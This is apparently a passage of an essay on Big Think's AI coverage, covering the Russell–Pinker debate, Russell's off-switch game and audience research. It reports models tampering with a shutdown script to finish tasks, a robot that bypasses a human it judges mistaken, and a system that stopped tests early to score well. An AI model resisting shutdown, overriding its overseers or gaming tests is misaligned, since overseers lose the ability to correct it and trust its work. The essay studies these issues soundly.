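Russell credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the concern that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would seek computing power and other resources because these help with almost any goal. Russell said that no serious thinker in the field was worried about a will to dominate. Pinker replied that the frightening stories all involve a machine with one absurdly simple goal, such as curing cancer by any means. He said that real products have more than one goal. For example, a car has to get somewhere, but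 it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Russell thought the number of goals made no difference. A machine's goals, however many it has, amount to a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. Nobody would think to specify the colour of the sky, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser tends to push anything left out of its goals to an extreme if that helps achieve them. He doubted that testing would catch every such mistake, since Intel had tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a fault in its arithmetic.

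Russell also gave an example from LeCun, who had told him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. His best reply was that if the world is, as Russell argued, too complicated for engineers to foresee how a machine might fail, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everyone without slow experiments of its own. He thought that worrying about such machines diverted talent that would be better used on climate change. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. They disagreed mostly about whether people had to discuss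 the disaster to avoid it.

On that question Russell has the better case, since engineers can't build a safeguard against a failure that nobody has described. Pinker also relied on a low opinion of AI that is now out of date. He said that AI had in some ways "already hit the wall", and complained that a request for fast food other than McDonald's produced a list of McDonald's. Current models handle such requests easily. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had written that there would probably never be an economic motivation to build machines that surpass the human mind, but several of the world's most valuable companies now have one.

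### Do models resist being switched off?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, have since tested the point about survival on real models. They gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the computer down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or tamper with the script.

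In results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to. The group's paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covers more models and wordings and reports rates of up to 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, and may simply have put the first instruction ahead of the second. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer wording greatly reduced resistance, though some models still resisted.

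Even on the more mundane explanation, a model removed an off switch because the switch was in the way of its task. This is the mechanism described in the argument that Pinker called fallacious, and it requires no fear of death. The experiments don't show that such behaviour is inevitable, and clear instructions usually prevented it. But Pinker's confidence that customers would reject such a machine looks misplaced, because o3 was already on sale when Palisade tested it.

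## Stuart Russell's interview and the videos since 2021

Russell outlined his proposal for building machines that would have a reason not to disable their own off switch in *How to stop runaway AI*, an interview published by Big Think's sister publication, Freethink. The interview is undated, but Freethink's editors mention the "latest crop of generative AI tools", so it probably dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

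Russell did not think those tools were necessarily a significant threat, but he thought they were a useful demonstration because people could now imagine having "artificial general intelligence on tap" and see the risks. He sounded more worried on the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos*, where he complained that companies were releasing such systems onto "hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people". His larger concern there was about later systems that would be more powerful than people, and he called keeping power over them "a good trick if you can do it".

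### Why a fixed objective fails

Russell (2022) gives the full argument in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Almost all AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for the board game Go because the rules define winning completely. Outside games, it has the problem he had raised with Pinker, that any list of goals leaves things out. Russell compares this to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

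YouTube's recommendation system, which helps decide who sees Big Think's clips, is a milder case. Quanta Magazine described how the company set the system to maximise viewing time. One researcher found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and that footage of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. The engineers presumably wanted neither result, but recommending extreme videos was one way to increase viewing time.

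Freethink's editors misstate Russell's argument in their introduction. They write that machines built in the standard way are flawed because they "don't actually understand the world around them". But a machine that understood the world perfectly could still have the wrong objective, and would be better at achieving that objective. In the essay, Russell says a catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who can't fully specify what they want.

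His alternative rests on three principles, which Quanta Magazine took from his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, ultimately, from what people do.

"What people do" here includes giving orders, making choices and leaving things alone. An unbroken vase on a shelf, for example, gives a machine some evidence that the owner wants it that way.

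The editors also write that Russell wants machines "explicitly programmed to defer to humans". But in his proposal, the machine defers because that is the best way to help, given its goal and its uncertainty, not because a separate rule requires it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when a machine would defer in this way in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action on a person's behalf has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

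Suppose the robot is thinking of booking its owner an expensive hotel room, the example Quanta Magazine uses. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she would love the room, which would be worth +40 to her, and a 30% chance that she would hate the expense, which would be worth −60. Its options then have these average values:

- Booking at once: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−60) = 10
- Switching itself off: 0
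- Letting her decide: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28

The robot does best by waiting, even though it thinks booking is probably a good idea. The extra 18 points are the losses she prevents by pressing the switch when booking the room would be a mistake.

Her decision gives the robot useful information. If she presses the switch, the robot learns that the room was a bad choice. It would learn nothing about the room from a lightning strike that cut the power, so it would have good reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her.

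Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. They define the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the person, π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of that value, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. In the hotel example Δ is 28 − 10 = 18. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

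### When the person makes mistakes

The figure of 28 holds only if the owner always judges correctly, and people don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

Extending the hotel example shows how much error the robot would tolerate. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the room is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 23.4, still far more than booking at once. The robot would do better by ignoring her only if she were wrong more than about 39% of the time. That threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

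| Robot's confidence that she would love the room | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 28 | 39% |
| 95% | 35 | 38 | 7% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more realistically, that people err mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

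Russell replies that machines must learn how people make mistakes. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose. Machines should instead allow for the limits of human thinking and infer that the player wanted to win but missed something.

This is a good answer to how a machine could learn what people want. It is less reassuring about the off switch, because a machine with a detailed theory of human error can also decide that pressing the switch was an error. It would be right about the toddler, but a better theory of human error doesn't rule out the dangerous case, where the machine is confident and wrong.

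The proposal depends on the machine having the right amount of doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct and one with too little confidence would be ineffective. They also found that the drawbacks of keeping a machine deferential grew when it had more actions to choose from. That is awkward for a safety method, since the machines people most need to control are likely to have the most options.

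The game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges this and leaves it for later research.

Russell lists further difficulties in the essay. People's preferences change, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. Different people also want different things. Even a complete solution would not stop somebody from deploying a badly designed system, and he points out that the record on malicious software gives little reason for optimism.

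### How far language models follow the design

Developers build most of today's language models differently. They first train them to predict human writing, then adjust them using scores from people's ratings or automatic tests. In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell raised the concern that systems trained to imitate people may take on human-like goals. In his own design, a helpful robot should know that its owner wants coffee without wanting coffee itself.

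The second stage of training is closer to his proposal, because people's ratings are evidence of what they prefer. But training then pushes the AI to maximise the score, as in the standard model. The OpenAI system that learned to stop programming tests early scored well without doing what its developers wanted.

Russell says the main difference between his approach and the standard one is that a machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it is running. Chatbots do some of this, since users correct them mid-conversation and a model may ask what someone meant before starting a long task. But developers do not normally build in an explicit estimate of the user's preferences that would make deference the best choice, as it is in the hotel example. A model may accept a shutdown because it was trained to follow instructions, which is useful but gives no guarantee like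 the one in the game.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that Russell's approach could work with deep learning, though it needed more research. But in 2022 Russell predicted that over the next decade the field would move back from relying on deep learning alone towards systems made of separate parts, built on logic and probability. Such systems might have made it easier to build in uncertainty about human preferences. Four years later the leading language models are still large deep-learning networks, and his description of their understanding as "brittle and often parrot-like" is out of date.

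### What Big Think's newer videos are about

Big Think has meanwhile moved towards more practical questions. Its AI topic pages from late 2023 to autumn 2025 list 18 videos with running times, and another page of recent videos adds two. The following count groups all 20 by Big Think's short descriptions.

| Main subject | Videos |
|---|---|
| Work and business | 5 |
| Information, bias and free speech | 3 |
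| Philosophy and human flourishing | 3 |
| Consciousness | 2 |
| Science and technological progress | 2 |
| Machines with power of their own | 1 |
| OpenAI as a company | 1 |
| Other subjects, with AI at most a side issue | 3 |

Only one video in 20 is clearly about machines gaining power, though a speaker may touch on the danger in a video about something else. The count leaves out Harris's video on "God-like AI", which isn't on these pages, and doesn't cover 2021, 2022 or 2026. Still, this is a large change from 2020, when Big Think put the threat to the species in a compilation's title.

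The videos on work are mostly encouraging. Big Think's *Artificial Intelligence* page for mid-2024 features Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who suggests that the future of AI may be "co-intelligence", with people and machines working together. A speaker in a three-minute video on the page from early 2025 argues that AI has increased employment in the United States. Another video, *Don't be the dinosaur*, urges people to try the new systems so they can help their organisations adapt. Its speaker is probably Michael Watkins, who uses the same comparison in a class for Big Think's paying members.

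Eric Siegel, who has worked in the field since 1991, is more sceptical. In Big Think's *Latest Videos* he is "horrified" by the hype around generative AI. In another video, on Big Think's page from late 2024, he argues that business projects fail because managers focus too much on the impressive technology. Unlike Russell, who worries about what happens when AI works too well, Siegel worries about companies misusing it.

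Other speakers discuss who controls AI and how it affects public debate. Jacob Mchangama, a scholar of free speech, argues in a video on Big Think's page from autumn 2025 that if the people controlling AI are biased, its output will be biased too. He proposes making AI completely open source. This would make it harder for a few companies to decide what everyone's chatbot may say, but it is hard to reconcile with Russell's concern about off switches, because nobody can switch off every copy of a powerful model once people have downloaded it.

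In the one video about machines with power of their own, the speaker asks what would happen if someone incorporated an AI, making it "a legal person" that could make its own decisions. Bach had compared AI to corporations, and in this scenario an AI legally becomes a corporation. A machine that could own property, sign contracts and hire people might gain a great deal of power without having to disable its off switch.

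On Big Think's page from mid-2025, Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, says technologists need philosophy when they build planetary-scale systems, and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan asks whether people are ready for AI to change how they think. Steve Quake, on Big Think's page from around the start of 2024, hopes AI could reveal cancer before symptoms appear. Big Think credits a partner organisation on three of the 20 videos, including those with McCord and Quake, who each work for the credited partner.

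None of the 20 videos is mainly about creativity, which Big Think covers in writing. For instance, the novelist Ken Liu has written about AI as a new artistic medium, and the psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak about whether a machine could write authentic poetry. Some written pieces discuss the dangers, including an interview in which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls the fixation on AGI misplaced. But the written pieces also strongly emphasize work, and Big Think introduced one connected with James Barrat's book *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* as offering clues to the future of employment.

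The release of ChatGPT is one likely reason for the change. Before then, a video about AI had to be largely about the future, because few viewers had used a system that could do much for them. Afterwards, many viewers had one at work and wanted to know how to use it.

Big Think's main series is now *The Big Think Interview*. By mid-2026 its page listed 20 earlier episodes, ranging from seven minutes to an hour and 19 minutes. Half were shorter than 20 minutes. Their subjects include the fall of Bronze Age civilisations, psychopathy and the nature of time. None of the descriptions mentions the dangers of AI.

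### What is known about the effect on viewers

There is no good evidence of how Big Think's AI videos have affected people's views. The nearest evidence comes from research on the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

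In two of the experiments, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

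Hoes and Gilardi did not study Big Think's interviews or any other videos. A clip may persuade more than a headline because viewers spend several minutes with an expert who seems to be talking directly to them. But people choose which clips to watch, and many who click on a warning about AI may already be worried.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also can't show whether warnings about extinction change what governments and funders pay attention to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses that question and finds little support for the complaint that such warnings distract from current harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, since attention to current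 harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

A different approach is to estimate how much viewing time a given amount of money buys. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched, which they usually assumed was a third. A five-minute video with 100,000 views thus counts as about 165,000 viewer-minutes. They adjusted the total for the audience's importance, how well the videos conveyed their message and how much the evaluator agreed with it, then divided by the cost.

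Good channels scored roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, but the figures are very sensitive to the data and to judgement. One creator replied that correcting his costs and viewing times raised his score from 18 to 389.

Big Think is not among the channels they discuss, and its score would be hard to interpret. The formula measures how long people watch and how much the evaluator values the message, but not whether viewers understood or believed it. An evaluator worried about extinction would score Tegmark's clips positively for their message and might score Pinker's negatively, which would offset some of the channel's positive score.
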